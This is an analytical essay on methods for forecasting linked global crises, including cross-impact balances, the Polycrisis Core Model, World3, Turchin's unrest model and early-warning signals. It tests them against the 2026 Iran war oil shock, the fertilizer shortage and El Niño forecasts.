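Chains of models require numerical inputs, but much of what experts know about politics or trade bans is not numerical. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed *cross-impact analysis* in the United States in the 1960s to use such knowledge. Experts give each event a probability, then fill in a table showing how each event would change the probabilities of the others if it happened. A computer picks an event, randomly determines whether it happens, adjusts the other probabilities and moves on to the next event. After many runs, each event's revised probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

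Experts using the method must estimate many probabilities, and their estimates often break the consistency rules described in the previous section. In 2006 the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a simpler version, *cross-impact balances*, which needs no probabilities. Analysts list the possible states of each part of a system and score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every other. They then look for combinations in which each part is in the state that the other parts' states favour.

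An invented example links a country's harvest, grain exports and public finances, each of which can be in a good or a bad state. A poor harvest tempts the government to restrict exports, which costs it tax revenue and foreign currency. A government short of money cuts fertiliser subsidies, which hurts the next harvest. In the table, positive scores are pushes towards the bad state and negative scores towards the good one.

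| Current state | Push on harvest | Push on exports | Push on finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor harvest | – | +2 | +2 |
| Normal harvest | – | −2 | −1 |
| Restricted exports | 0 | – | +1 |
| Open exports | 0 | – | −1 |
| Strained finances | +1 | +1 | – |
| Sound finances | −1 | −1 | – |

An analyst tests a combination by adding up the pushes on each part. With a poor harvest, open exports and sound finances, the pushes on exports total 2 − 1, or +1. That favours restrictions, so open exports do not fit. A total of zero fits either state. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations.

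| Harvest | Exports | Finances | Push on harvest | Push on exports | Push on finances | Parts that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Open | Sound | −1 | −3 | −2 | None |
| Normal | Open | Strained | +1 | −1 | −2 | Harvest, finances |
| Normal | Restricted | Sound | −1 | −3 | 0 | Exports |
| Normal | Restricted | Strained | +1 | −1 | 0 | Harvest, exports |
| Poor | Open | Sound | −1 | +1 | +1 | All three |
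| Poor | Open | Strained | +1 | +3 | +1 | Exports |
| Poor | Restricted | Sound | −1 | +1 | +3 | Harvest, finances |
| Poor | Restricted | Strained | +1 | +3 | +3 | None |

The only self-consistent combinations are those in which food, climate and finance all go well or all go badly. A planner who prepares for a poor harvest but assumes sound finances is relying on a combination that tends not to last.

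The result leaves out timing, which a forecaster needs. In the earlier example of a country with a poor harvest, open exports and sound finances, all three parts are under equal pressure to change, so the scores cannot show which will change first. The country returns to the good combination if the harvest recovers first, but ends up in the bad one if the government restricts exports or runs short of money first.

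The bad combination also depends on leaving out the weather. If good rain adds −2 to the push on the harvest, the harvest will be normal whatever the state of the government's finances, so only the good combination survives. If drought adds +2, only the bad combination survives. Zambia's quick recovery from the 2024 drought is more consistent with this than with a permanent trap.

### The Polycrisis Core Model

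The Cascade Institute, the Canadian research centre that Homer-Dixon leads, has applied cross-impact balances to the whole world. It chose this method because, according to its *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), qualitative methods cannot combine causal influences of different sizes across many systems. The institute also regards most numerical models as biased towards physical processes, which are easier to measure than political ones.

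*Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) describes the latest version, which divides the world into 11 systems, including food, energy, the economy, health and types of government. Each system has three to five possible states. The economy, for instance, can be in "guided growth" or "unmanaged economic failure". This gives 4.05 million combinations, of which only 11 are self-consistent.

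The team scored, from −3 to +3, the effect they expect each state of a system to have in 2040 on each state of the other systems. The scores for one state's effects on another system must add up to zero, so a state that makes one outcome more likely must make others less likely. The model then adjusts each inconsistent combination one step at a time, changing the system that fits worst and making only changes the team considers possible, until it reaches one of the 11 consistent ones. The table shows three that Homer-Dixon considers among the most important.

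| Combination | Main features | Share of all combinations that lead to it | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal blocs | Illiberal democracies in rival blocs, civil and proxy wars, low growth | 41% | 66 |
| Mad Max | Very weak states, widespread violence, economic failure, failed industrial farming | 17% | 103 |
| Hope Attractor | Strong democracies, world order based on rules, low violence, breakthroughs in clean energy and farming | 1.3% | 85 |

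All three include warming of 2.5 to 4°C.

The third column counts starting points, most of which look nothing like today's world, so its shares are not probabilities. In the small example, three of the eight combinations lead to the good outcome, three lead to the bad one, and two could go either way. This does not mean that a country has about an even chance of a permanent crisis. The shares also depend on how finely the team divided each system, so splitting one state into two would change the count without changing anything in the world.

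A more basic problem is that the scores record how confident the team is that one state promotes another, but the model adds them up as if they measured the strength of the effect. A near-certain but slight effect of harvests on government stability would get a 3, while a possible but devastating effect of war on harvests might get a 1. A zero can mean that there is no link, that the evidence is too uncertain to judge or that opposite effects cancel out. The total of 1,832 judgements covers every cell in the matrix, including these zeros.

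Homer-Dixon goes too far when he says that the Hope Attractor is "neither speculative nor aspirational" and that the model shows it is real. The mathematics establishes that the combination is self-consistent given the team's scores, but the scores are judgements about 2040 that nobody can check yet. He also reports that one of the combinations leading to it is only four steps from the current state of the world. But the model counts a step from medium to low rates of disease the same as a step from 2.5–4°C of warming to less than 2.5°C, so four steps could require very large changes.

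The institute plans to publish the full matrix so that others can change it. The most useful check would be to vary the scores at random by one point, thousands of times, and count how often each of the 11 combinations still appears. A combination that nearly always appeared would deserve much more attention than one that depended on a few doubtful scores. Homer-Dixon's presentation does not include such a test.

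### Whether linked scenarios improve forecasts

There is very little evidence that linked scenarios make forecasts more accurate. NGFS says its scenarios "are not forecasts". The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* describes a tool for exploring plausible futures, but Homer-Dixon (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 summary*, wrote that the model "predicts the entire global system's future states". The model's predictions concern 2040, so nobody can score them for many years.

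Some older evidence suggests that scenarios can make forecasts worse. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada and Japan. They tended to raise their probability for each scenario as they imagined it, until the probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was stronger among the open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. A linked scenario carries the same danger because it is also a detailed story, although Tetlock's scenarios did not come from a model.

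Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether linked scenarios improve forecasts. They could ask two groups of forecasters the same questions about grain prices, export bans and missed debt payments over the next year, give only one group a linked scenario, and compare the groups' Brier scores. A third group could receive the base rates, which might help more than the scenario.

### Attaching probability questions to scenarios

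In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasting tournaments. Scenarios help people imagine unfamiliar futures but do not show which is more likely. Tournaments produce accurate probabilities, but mostly for narrow questions that are resolved within a year or so. They suggest starting with a few contrasting scenarios and working backwards to early events that would be more likely in some than in others. Forecasters then estimate the probabilities of those events, and their estimates show which scenario the world seems to be approaching. Conditional trees also use informative early events, but they start from a single outcome.

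In the small example, a planner could compare a scenario in which the poor harvest leads to a lasting crisis with one in which the country recovers. Suppose the planner thinks the crisis is 30 percent likely, and that the government has an 80 percent chance of restricting exports by December in the crisis scenario and a 20 percent chance in the recovery. The overall chance of restrictions is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 percent. If the government restricts exports by then, the chance of the crisis scenario rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent. If it does not, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

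The planner can also estimate the probability of the crisis scenario before December. If a group of good forecasters puts the chance of export restrictions at 60 percent, and the planner's 80 and 20 percent are right, their forecast implies a two-thirds probability for the crisis scenario. The forecasters may never have thought about the scenario itself, which keeps its details from swaying their judgment.

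Linked scenarios make such questions easier to find because they show where the paths separate. They also show which signs are likely to appear together. If the planner added a second sign with the same 80 and 20 percent probabilities, such as a cut in fertiliser subsidies, and treated it as independent evidence, seeing both would raise the chance of the crisis to 87 percent. But if subsidy cuts always accompany export restrictions, the second sign adds nothing and the chance stays at 63 percent.

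The proposal has two weak points. First, the planner's percentages assume that one of the two scenarios will happen, but real futures often match neither, so there should be a third option for everything else. Second, forecasting tournaments have a good record on the short-term questions themselves, which doesn't establish that the answers to a group of them show which long-term scenario is coming. That inference depends on the 80 and 20 percent figures, which are also somebody's judgement about how one crisis affects another. For food and debt, a few harvests would be enough to start checking those figures. For the world in 2040, the early questions may be the only part that anyone can score in time to act on the results.

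## Systems models and what their projections got right

Systems models simulate quantities year by year, which adds the timing that cross-impact balances leave out. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as a country's debt, its grain reserve or the number of goats in a herd. A *flow* adds to a stock or drains it, as births add to a herd and sales reduce it. *Feedback* occurs when the size of a stock affects its own flows. It can reinforce growth, since more goats have more kids, or restrain it, since more goats leave less grass for each. A *delay* is the time between a change and the response to it.

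### How a delay makes a system overshoot

Suppose a pasture can feed 100,000 goats indefinitely and 20,000 graze on it now. The herd grows by up to half each year, and herders slow its growth as the pasture fills:

next year's herd = this year's herd × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − herd / capacity)]

The table shows three versions, in thousands of goats. In the first, herders know the current ratio of herd to capacity. In the second, they rely on surveys that are two years old. In the third, the surveys are also two years old, and each year overgrazing permanently reduces the pasture's capacity by one goat for every five above it.

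| Year | No delay | Two-year delay | Two-year delay and damage to the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| 4 | 62 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 84 | 119 | 119 |
| 8 | 95 | 136 | 136 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 | 99 |
| 12 | 100 | 74 | 52 |
| 14 | 100 | 79 | 39 |

Without a delay, the herd levels off at the number the pasture can feed. With a delay, the herd is already too large in year 6, but the herders are using a survey from year 4 that shows 75,000 goats and room for more. If the pasture isn't damaged, the herd falls and then rises again towards 100,000. If it is damaged, the herd falls to 39,000, and the pasture can then feed only 63,000.

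*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) reaches a similar result with a deliberately simple model of resources, waste and growth. The model always settles down if growth responds to waste immediately, but delays may make it unstable.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known systems model is World3. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented it in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It simulates population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, using world averages. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) describes it as having 12 stocks, with delays and interlocking feedback.

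The "standard run" assumes no great change in how people behave. Industry grows and uses up resources, so extracting what remains takes more and more capital. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) reports that extraction in the model takes 5 percent of all capital until half the resources are gone, but 50 percent once only 30 percent remain. Too little capital is then left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output per person falls sharply from about 2015, and food and health services decline as a result. Death rates rise from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030.

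Meadows and colleagues then added one remedy after another.

| Assumptions added to the standard run | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| None | Depletion of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new ones by three-quarters | Pollution |
| All of the above, and three-quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| All of the above, and doubled crop yields | Pollution |
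| All of the above, and perfect birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together |
| New technology, and deliberate limits on population and industrial growth | No collapse |

The book did not predict that resources would run out by about 1990 or that collapse would come by 2000, though critics have often said it did. Meadows and colleagues wrote that the timing of events in the model was "not meaningful" and that they could not forecast world food production in 2015. They compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without saying when or where. They also left out wars, epidemics, trade and politics, and considered each run valid only until growth ends.

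Despite these disclaimers, the book also makes a conditional forecast that can be proved wrong. It states "with some confidence" that, without major change, population and industrial growth will stop within a century, which means by about 2072.

The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that scarcity would raise prices, which would lead firms to find substitutes. Turner replies that the model needs no prices because its equations already reflect how economies have responded to scarcity. But those responses date from before 1970, so they may be a poor guide to a much more severe shortage.

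### How well the scenarios matched later data

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the original World3 model's output with later data, and Turner extended the comparison in 2014. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) and *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) also compared World3's output with later data, but used a version of the model revised in 2004.

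| Comparison | Data | Scenarios compared | Best fit | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2008 | 8 variables, 1970–2000 | Standard, technology, stabilised | Standard | Typical error under 20% for all but the death rate |
| Herrington | 10 variables, mostly from 1990 to 2015–2020 | The same three, and doubled resources | Technology (7 variables) and doubled resources (6) | Most levels within 20%, but recent trends often far off |
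| Nebel and colleagues | 8 variables, about 50 years | Standard, doubled resources | Standard, narrowly | Total error of 0.332, against 0.347 for doubled resources |

The projected levels match the observed ones well for projections this long, but some of the agreement is luck. In Turner's first comparison, the standard run's population was close to the real one because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model, and the two errors cancelled.

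Resource depletion, which causes the standard run's collapse, was also the hardest variable to check. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 percent of the world's original fossil energy remained in 2000, depending on how much there was to begin with. Every scenario fell within that range, so Turner could not tell from the data which was right.

Herrington counted a scenario as the best fit for a variable only if both its level and its recent rate of change were reasonably close to the data, and counted every scenario in a tie. The standard run came third, as a best fit for four variables. The two leading scenarios, doubled resources and the technology scenario, had barely diverged by 2020, and Herrington warns that a few more data points could change the ranking. The doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse, while the technology scenario ends in a moderate decline.

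Herrington's figures for recent trends are less reassuring than those for levels. For food per person, the model's change over the last five years differed from the real change by −193 to −342 percent, depending on the scenario. Any figure below −100 percent means the two moved in opposite directions. Herrington notes that these percentages look large partly because the real changes were small. But the model still got the direction wrong in all four scenarios, and forecasting a turning point depends on getting the direction right.

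Nebel and colleagues also used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings to fit the data, which cut the total error by 18 percent, to 0.272. The fit improved for population, industrial output, pollution, services and the ecological footprint. It got worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubled.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. Recalibration raised the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 to 102 percent. Adjusting many settings by computer can compensate for a fault in one part of a model by distorting another, so the better fit does not show that the recalibrated model is more realistic.

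### Why a good fit before the peak is weak evidence about the fall

In the goat example, the herds in the second and third versions are identical until year 9. A researcher who only counted goats each year could not tell a temporary dip from a permanent loss until after the peak. The two versions differ in the condition of the soil, which goat counts don't measure.

World3 has the same difficulty with resources. When Nebel and colleagues started their parameter search with a larger initial stock of resources, they ended with a larger stock and a slightly smaller error. Fifty years of data are therefore not enough to determine the size of that stock, on which the timing of the collapse depends. Nebel and colleagues conclude that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon" and that the model is valid only while its variables are still rising.

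None of the three comparisons tests World3 against a simple extrapolation of 1970 trends. Most of the variables rose or fell smoothly afterwards, so an extrapolation might have done well too. The errors show that World3 fits the data, but without that baseline they don't show whether it predicts better than extrapolation.

Turner made the claim that is easiest to check. In August 2014 he wrote that the world appeared to be "on the cusp of collapse", with industrial output per person due to start falling sharply in about 2015. His industrial data ended in 2007. The economist Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, first posted the year before, called this "a pretty big call" with 2015 less than four months away. Nine years after Turner's paper, Nebel and colleagues still saw only slower growth in industrial output and no turning point, so the forecast was wrong about the date.

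The forecast was less clearly wrong about the mechanism. Turner had also run the model with cheaper extraction, to represent technologies such as fracking, which delayed the collapse by one or two decades and made it steeper. This result is reasonable, but it means that the absence of a collapse in 2015 is only weak evidence against the model. Because changing one assumption can move the forecast by twenty years, it needs a stated range of dates before anyone can grade it.

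One reply to the charge that a good fit proves little comes from Turner, who argues that a serious flaw in one part of such an interconnected model would spread and spoil the fit elsewhere. This has some force, but the cancelling errors in birth and death rates show that flaws can also offset one another and leave the fit intact.

The model's defenders also reply that its structure matters more than its numbers. Critics had changed three industrial settings by 10 percent and got very different results. Turner repeated the test and found that the changes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Nebel and colleagues also found overshoot and collapse in every variant they tried. These results support the general pattern if the model's structure is right, but they also confirm that small changes can greatly shift the date of collapse.

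Turner's third reply is the most useful because it checks the mechanism directly. Oil producers get back roughly 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they use, so extraction takes 5–10 percent of the output. World3 gives extraction a similar share of capital when about half the resources remain. But the collapse depends on that share later climbing to 50 percent, and the oil data do not reach that far.

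A projection can also match the data for the wrong reason. In the standard run, death rates rise from about 2020, and Nebel and colleagues note that the world's death rate did rise that year, for the first time since 1964. The modeled rise results from a lack of food and health services, but COVID-19 was the main cause of the actual rise, and World3 does not include epidemics.

The recalibrated model puts the start of the collapse between 2024 and 2030. To test that projection fairly, someone should specify now how far industrial output per person must fall by 2030, and for how long, to count as the start of a collapse.

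### Turchin's forecast of unrest around 2020

Peter Turchin, who trained as a population ecologist, applied feedback models to politics. In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, he forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. His index of political stress multiplies three pressures:

political stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of state finances

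In Turchin's model, when workers are plentiful, wages stagnate and discontent grows, while employers' profits create more rich people. More of the rich and highly educated compete for a roughly fixed number of powerful positions, and some of those who lose turn against the government. Rising public debt leaves the state less able to respond. The model multiplies these three pressures together, so stress rises quickly when all of them increase at once. Turchin also noted that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak might be due around 2020.

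The decade went roughly as Turchin expected. Large protests, some violent, followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. In a 2020 assessment in *PLOS ONE*, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased greatly in the United States and in several western European countries. They were evaluating Turchin's own forecast, but they used an existing database of events rather than their own impressions.

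Turchin's forecast deserves credit because he published it in advance and specified a period, a direction and a mechanism. But he didn't specify how much unrest would count as a correct forecast. Far fewer people died in the unrest of 2020 than in the racial massacres of 1919–1921, so a reader who expected a repeat of the 1920 peak could call the forecast wrong.

One success also says little about the mechanism, because unrest could have risen for other reasons. Suppose a reader in 2010 thought Turchin's theory had a 20 percent chance of being right. If it was right, more unrest was 90 percent likely, and if it was wrong, 50 percent likely, since unrest either rises or falls from one decade to the next. After the rise, the chance that the theory is right becomes:

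(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.31

The successful projections for western Europe are weaker evidence than they seem, because protest increased in many parts of the world in the 2010s. The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones could have contributed in all these countries at once. A stronger test would rank countries by political stress in advance and check whether unrest grew most where stress was highest.

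### Slow recovery as a sign of a tipping point

Another approach is to look for signs of fragility in the data without modelling the causes. In the picture of a ball in a basin, the ball rolls back more slowly after a small push when the basin is shallower. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*.

Suppose a price is pushed away from its normal level and a share *a* of the gap remains a month later. After two months, a quarter of the gap remains if *a* is 0.5, and 81 percent remains if *a* is 0.9. At the higher value, small shocks accumulate because earlier ones fade more slowly, and the variance of the price, which is proportional to 1 / (1 − a²), is about four times as high. Analysts therefore watch for a rise in both *a* and the variance.

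The best evidence comes from an experiment that Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake until its food web changed, and used a neighbouring lake as a comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found slowing before eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past (*PNAS*, 2008). That result is weaker because they looked only at cases where a shift had occurred, and Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that choosing cases this way can make chance patterns look like warnings.

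In *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, Kovalenko and Sornette (2012) distinguish between how fast a system recovers from a small disturbance and how large a disturbance it can survive. This distinction explains many of the misses, because slowing down measures only the first kind of resilience. A large enough shock can push a system into a different state even if it had been recovering quickly from small ones. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen concluded in 2010 that such shocks caused the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland's ice, which came without warning. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues also found no slowing before major stock-market crashes, although prices did become more variable (*PLOS ONE*, 2016).

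False alarms arise because variance also increases when the shocks themselves get larger, and because short records are noisy. With 24 months of prices and a true *a* of 0.5, an analyst's estimate could easily fall anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85. Tipping points are also rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 3 percent of systems are about to tip, and a test detects 80 percent of those but also gives a warning for 10 percent of the others. Only one warning in five will be correct.

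These signs are even less reliable for predicting dates. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used them to estimate that the Atlantic current that helps warm Europe would collapse around 2057, with a range of 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty in the data and the assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065 (*Science Advances*, 2024).

### Using a systems model in a forecast

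A systems model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. In the goat example with damage to the land, the herd peaks at 136,000 and falls to 39,000. If the government responds by opening a quarter more pasture, the herd peaks at 172,000 and falls to 48,000, so more goats are lost. If it instead publishes its surveys after one year rather than two, the herd peaks at 106,000 and falls only to 94,000. Someone who thought only about the shortage of grass would probably have chosen the new pasture.

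The comparison depends less on the model's settings than the numbers do. If the herd grows by at most 40 percent a year instead of 50, it still overshoots, but it peaks a year later and falls to 65,000 instead of 39,000. A modest error in this one setting would therefore have made a forecast of 39,000 badly wrong.

Forecasters can also use a model to decide which links to investigate. For a country facing drought and debt, a simple model might show that the main danger is the delay between a failed harvest and the arrival of imported grain. The forecaster can then use port and shipping records to measure that delay and set the probabilities.

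Anyone who still needs a date from a systems model should run every version that fits the past about equally well and report the share of versions in which the crisis begins by each year. This gives a range that can be scored, but the range will still be too narrow if all the versions leave out the same thing, as all versions of World3 leave out wars and epidemics.

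## The 2026 oil, fertilizer and El Niño shocks as a test

A war upset many of institutions' forecasts for 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against energy facilities in the region. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, fell sharply. According to the World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far*, Brent crude briefly reached nearly $120 a barrel, about two-thirds above its pre-war price. Oil fell almost to that level by the end of June, after a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding. The conflict then flared up again, and in mid-October Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that oil was above $100.

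The closure of the strait also caused a fertilizer shortage. Gulf producers turn natural gas into ammonia and urea, which supply crops with nitrogen, and ship much of their output through the strait. The war, the oil shock and the fertilizer shortage form a cascade. A very strong El Niño developed in the Pacific in the same year, and because it has a separate origin, the combination is a compound event. All of these shocks could reduce the food supply in 2027.

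### Who gave odds beforehand

The main economic forecasters do not appear to have published a probability of war with Iran or of a long closure of the strait. The World Economic Forum's January ranking included no probabilities either. Energy analysts had discussed a closure for decades, but without an agreed probability.

A forecast of average growth could hardly have shown the danger. Suppose an economist in January had seen a 5 percent chance that the strait would close and expected a closure to cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points. That would have lowered the average forecast by 0.045 points, which disappears in rounding. A fertilizer importer needed to know the 5 percent chance itself. A shortage was nearly certain once the strait closed, so the chance of closure was the figure missing from any estimate of how likely the whole cascade was.

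After the war began, the IMF mostly responded with scenarios. Its April *World Economic Outlook* replaced the usual baseline with a "reference forecast" that assumed the disruption would fade by mid-2026. It also added scenarios in which the conflict lasted longer.

El Niño is the only one of the three shocks with a clear published probability. Reuters' *Strong El Niño Could Push 49 Mn More People into Acute hunger* (2026) cites an August WFP report that puts the chance of a very strong event at 81 percent. Three El Niños between 1982 and 2025 clearly passed the usual threshold of 2°C above average, a base rate of about 7 percent a year. If a very strong event happens, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04, against 0.86 for the base rate. That comparison overstates the forecast's skill, because by August the ocean was already warm and the hardest months for predicting El Niño had passed.

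Forecasters also gave useful warning of a drought in Central America. In allAfrica's *How a Record-Breaking El Niño Could Deepen Global Hunger* (2026), Richard Choularton of WFP says that before El Niño was officially under way, forecasts had pointed to severe drought in the region's April–June growing season. The drought came, and farmers lost crops or had lower yields. However, Choularton works for an agency that issues such warnings, and one correct forecast is weak evidence of forecasting skill without a count of the failed ones.

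| Forecast made | Forecast | Position in mid-October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | IMF: world economy grows 3.3% in 2026 | IMF expects 3.1% | Open until 2027 |
| Before El Niño was official | Severe drought in Central America, April–June | Drought damaged or destroyed crops | Correct |
| April | IMF reference forecast: disruption fades by mid-2026 | Strait still disrupted, oil above $100 | Wrong |
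| August | 81% chance of a very strong El Niño | Very likely to be the strongest on record | Open, with the peak due by February |
| August | WFP: El Niño pushes 49 million more people into acute hunger | Early effects in Central America and the Sahel | Open |
| During 2026 | World cereal harvest close to a record | Northern wheat harvest over | Open until final estimates |
| October | IMF: strait reopens in March 2027 | Not yet due | Open |

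### Growth forecasts from January to October

Despite the war, the average private forecast of world growth in 2026 fell only 0.1 points between January and late September, to about 2.6 percent, according to the World Bank. Expected inflation rose by 0.8 points over the same period, to 3.4 percent.

The IMF's growth figures are higher than the consensus mainly because the IMF weights countries by purchasing power, which gives poorer, faster-growing countries more weight than market exchange rates do. Suppose rich countries grow by 2 percent and poor ones by 5 percent. If the poor ones have 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates and 40 percent by purchasing power, world growth is 2.75 percent by the first measure and 3.2 percent by the second. Comparing forecasters' revisions is therefore safer than comparing the levels of their forecasts.

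The next table shows the IMF's revisions after the war began.

| IMF forecast | Assumption about the disruption | Average oil price in 2026 | World growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, reference | Fades by mid-2026 | $82 | 3.1% |
| April, adverse | Lasts longer | $100 | 2.5% |
| July | Follows oil futures after the ceasefire and memorandum | $78 | 3.0% |
| October | Strait reopens in March 2027 | $96 | 3.1% |

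The war reduced growth somewhat. Gourinchas (2026), in *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities*, writes that the IMF would have raised its growth forecast to 3.4 percent without it. Other forecasters became more pessimistic between January and the spring. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, cut its projection to 2.8 percent in the first of its two outlooks that year, which also included a scenario of prolonged disruption.

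The IMF's adverse scenario is a rare chance to check a conditional forecast, because its condition nearly came true. Linear interpolation between the two April forecasts implies that an oil price of $96 would lower growth by almost half a percentage point from the reference forecast of 3.1 percent, but in October the IMF still expected 3.1 percent. Oil prices apparently affected growth less than the scenario implied, although the scenario probably also included financial stress that did not fully materialise.

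The oil price itself was much harder to predict. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) used futures prices to assume an average of $78 for the year, and by October the IMF's assumption was almost $18 higher. Because about half the year had already passed by July, prices for the rest of it had to average roughly $35 more than the futures had implied. The July update also judged the risks "more balanced than in April". Oman Observer's *Global economy faces sharp slowdown* describes attacks on tankers in the strait that same week. Yet the IMF's growth forecast rose by 0.1 percentage points between July and October. A good growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that an institution understood the shock, because an institution can be nearly right about the outcome even when it is badly wrong about a stressor.

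The October figure is also a forecast, made by the same institution with more than two months of the year left. Forecasters have often failed to recognise a recession even by October. The first proper estimate of growth in 2026 will come in 2027, and statisticians may revise it for years.

World totals also hide large errors for particular countries. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47 percent of economies. The IMF cut Saudi Arabia's forecast by 5 percentage points in three months, to a contraction of 3.3 percent, and expected Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10 percent each. 32 economies now account for 95 percent of world growth, compared with 54 in April. The stable world figure would have been little help to a finance minister in an oil-importing country with no AI industry.

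### Why the world economy held up

The World Bank gives four reasons for the resilience: energy markets adjusted quickly, governments provided support, AI-related investment was strong, and many developing countries had better economic policies than in earlier oil shocks. The clearest figures are for the first. According to Xinhua, the IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut growth by 0.9 points if suppliers had not responded. Gulf producers rerouted oil, others pumped more, and countries drew on their reserves. These responses and the world economy's lower dependence on oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

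These figures also help explain a recession warning that has not come true so far. In *On Resilience*, Roach (2026) reviews his own statement that "global recession risks are high and rising". He reasoned that an economy growing by 3 percent has little room before it falls to 2.5 percent, the threshold normally associated with a global recession. The IMF expected 3.4 percent growth without the war, so a loss of 0.9 percentage points would have brought growth down to that threshold. The threshold was a reasonable guide, but using it required estimating how much of the shock the rest of the system would absorb.

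Roach concedes the world has held up better than he expected, but still warns of a recession in 2027. Delayed effects could cause one, but the new warning needs a deadline and a probability too.

It is harder to say how much AI investment helped. Nouriel Roubini (2026), in *全球经济何以如此有韧性*, a column for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, calls it the most important of four reasons for the global economy's resilience. The others are market pressure on the US government, adjustments in trade and energy, and economic policy. The IMF's figures suggest that AI played a more modest role in absorbing this shock. The forecast of 3.4 percent without the war already reflected a technology boom, and subtracting the estimated net loss of 0.3 points gives the October forecast of 3.1 percent. That leaves no room for an additional boost from AI unless something else reduced growth by as much. Because the figures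 are rounded, the calculation could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points. AI probably did more to keep growth high before the shock, and to concentrate it in a few countries, than to cushion the loss of oil.

The episode supports the critics of polycrisis who stress that economies dampen shocks. But several of the buffers are stocks, which eventually run out. A country that lost 1 million barrels of oil a day and replaced them from a reserve of 400 million would be largely unaffected for about 13 months, then face the whole shortage at once. A forecaster who extrapolated from those 13 months would wrongly conclude that the country could manage without the oil.

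The buffers against another oil shock may now be shrinking. *IMF Warns Global Economy Nears Breaking Point As Oil Reserves Shrink* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency announced record emergency releases of oil in March and promised in September to speed them up. The US strategic reserve has reportedly fallen to its lowest level since 1982. Heavily indebted governments also have less room to subsidise fuel or food again. The same shock could therefore do more damage in 2027 than it did in 2026.

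### The IMF's assessment of the risks for 2027

Box 1.2 of the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assesses the risks around its main projection by charting the uncertainty in the growth and inflation forecasts and modeling a "Commodity and Bond Market Scenario". Pairing commodities with bonds makes sense for a forecaster of compound crises, because expensive oil can raise inflation, and therefore interest rates, just when governments need to borrow to pay for relief. The World Bank notes that borrowing has already become more expensive for developing countries because long-term bond yields in rich countries rose substantially after the conflict flared up again.

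Next year's growth and inflation figures can give only limited evidence of whether the IMF's ranges were too narrow, because they cover a single year. The scenario can be judged fairly only if commodity prices and bond yields both move roughly as it assumes.

The IMF thinks growth is more likely to fall short of its forecast than to exceed it. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (Hou, 2026) reports the IMF's view that further damage to energy facilities, cyberattacks or extreme weather could worsen the effects of a prolonged conflict. The IMF also finds that price rises caused by an actual loss of supply do more lasting harm than those caused by fear of one. A jump in the oil price may reflect either, so people watching the strait have reason to track tonnage and inventories as well. A fall in AI shares is another risk, with different causes.

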